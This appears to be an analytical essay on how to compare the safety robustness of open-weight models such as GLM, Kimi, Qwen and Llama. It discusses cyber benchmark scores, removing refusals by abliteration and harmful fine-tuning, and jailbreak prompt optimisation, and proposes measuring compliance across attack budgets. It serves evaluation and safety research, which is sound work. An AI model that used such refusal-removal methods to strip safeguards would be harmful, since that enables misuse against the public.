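GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, and CAISI later measured 61.1% for GLM-5.3. Some of the rise could reflect different ways of counting repeated attempts, but GLM-5.3 also did better than GLM-5.2 on Anthropic's internal benchmark. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, which is the obvious explanation for the improvement. Later training can evidently change a model's cyber abilities a lot in a short time, so a weak score for one Kimi or GLM model is a poor guide to how its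 successor will score.

The published results are less useful for comparing refusals because CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 malicious requests of its own, while Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on three public benchmarks. Both models' weights are available, so anyone with the hardware could give both models the same requests before and after abliterating them in the same way. The results would show whether GLM-5.3's later training had made its refusals easier or harder to remove.

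Even that experiment could not separate the effects of stronger safeguards from those of cyber training, because Z.ai said it would make both changes to GLM-5.3. Separating them would require intermediate versions of the model that Z.ai has not published. The experiment also could not show whether Chinese models are unusually fragile, because it would include no American model.

### Fragile and dangerous models

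Comparisons between lineages also go wrong when people treat the damage an attack does as a measure of the danger that results. Take two invented models that receive the same harmful fine-tuning:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate before | 10% | 60% |
| Compliance rate after | 95% | 95% |
| Increase | 85 points | 35 points |
| Share of refusals lost | 94% | 88% |

The altered copies of models A and B both answer 95% of harmful requests. Model A looks more fragile because its refusal rate fell further. For people who use the original weights, B is much more dangerous, because it answers six times as many harmful requests as A before anyone attacks it.

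The danger also depends on how accurate a model's answers are. Suppose A answers 80% of questions on dangerous knowledge correctly and B only 50%. Multiplying compliance by accuracy, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, gives 0.76 for the altered A and about 0.48 for the altered B. A would then be the more dangerous model after the attack, even though its original refusals were better.

Real models can change rank in a similar way. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, a small Gemma model gave fewer harmful answers than a small Qwen model before abliteration but more afterwards. Prompt attacks can also reorder models. *JailBound* (2026) compared models with 6 to 9 billion parameters and optimised its prompts for each one. Vicuna was the most vulnerable before optimisation, and OpenChat was the most vulnerable afterwards.

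The 85 points that A lost don't even show that it was easy to break. A may have needed far more harmful training than B to reach 95%, and a single large attack can't reveal this. Suppose the evaluator had also tried smaller attacks:

| Harmful training examples | Model A complies | Model B complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% |
| 10 | 20% | 90% |
| 100 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 95% |

B reaches 90% with ten examples, while A needs between 100 and 1,000. By this measure A is more robust, although it lost more than twice as many points as B.

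### A sounder comparison

A better test would apply the same kind of attack at several budgets and plot compliance against budget. The budget could be the number of harmful examples, the computing time or the number of attempts. Let $c_m(b)$ be model $m$'s compliance rate after an attack with budget $b$, and $a_m(b)$ its score on a test of general ability. The smallest budget that gets compliance to a chosen level $\tau$ without ruining the model is

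$$b_m^{*}(\tau)=\min\{\,b : c_m(b)\ge \tau \ \text{ and } \ a_m(b)\ge 0.9\,a_m(0)\,\}.$$

The second condition excludes altered models that have lost more than 10% of their ability score, a limit that Hossain and colleagues also used. They found that when accuracy on their main knowledge test fell by at least 10%, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions each fell by at least that much in 79 to 89% of cases. One good ability test can therefore detect most of the damage, but a study of cyber risk should also test cyber skills.

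Their results also suggest why it is worth testing several attack strengths. After full-strength harmful fine-tuning, the safety-trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B had similar harmfulness scores of 0.83 and 0.81. After a much weaker attack without any added defence, Llama scored 0.39 and Qwen 0.56. Llama may have been more resistant to the weak attack, or it may only have started from a lower score. Scores across the full range of attack strengths, including before any attack, would help to show which.

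Evaluators should tune the attack settings to each model, using the same number of tuning runs for all. The models should be similar in size and come from the same period. Evaluators should make equivalent requests in Chinese and English, and use judges they have checked against human readers in both languages.

Evaluators need several models from each developer to distinguish its usual practice from one good or bad release. For a claim about countries, the number of developers matters more than the number of models, because ten Qwen models mostly reflect the decisions of one company. With three developers from each country, chance alone would rank every developer from one country above every developer from the other 10% of the time, and with four from each, about 3% of the time. These figures assume that the developers work independently, and distillation from one another's models would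 undermine that assumption.

Some comparisons would remain confounded even under this design. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as the largest Llama 3 model, so evaluators would struggle to find an American open-weight model of similar size to compare it with. Reasoning models differ in how their developers trained them to reason, and nobody outside the companies can pair models with similar safety data. Any comparison with a closed model also leaves out attacks that require the weights.

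To isolate one of these causes, researchers could train several copies of one base model on different safety data and attack each copy at the same budgets. If refusals trained on one company's data lasted longer, the data would be the reason. To learn about a country's influence, they would need to identify a specific factor that the country changes, such as a legal requirement for certain refusals, and vary it in the same way.

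### Comparing the models people actually use

Most people who consult safety tests don't need to know what causes a difference between models. A hospital choosing between GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss must take each model as it is, including its size, training and weaknesses. If one model's agents are easier to hijack, the hospital should count that against it, even if the reason is its release date. Similarly, Deniz and colleagues leave vendors' filters on because users encounter the systems in that form.

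The same goes for governments trying to estimate the danger from a release. Criminals will choose from the models that exist, so statistically adjusting Kimi K3's results to the size of a small Llama would be of little use in estimating what they could do with Kimi K3. For this purpose, evaluators should attack each model as hard as a real attacker could and report how much harmful help it then gives.

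The causes of a model's safety results matter when someone wants to predict or change the next model. A developer needs to know whether better safety data would help, and a buyer who avoids every Chinese model is assuming that a model's country of origin predicts its behavior. A test of deployed models can justify rejecting DeepSeek V4 Pro for a particular job, but not rejecting an untested Qwen model because its developer is also Chinese.
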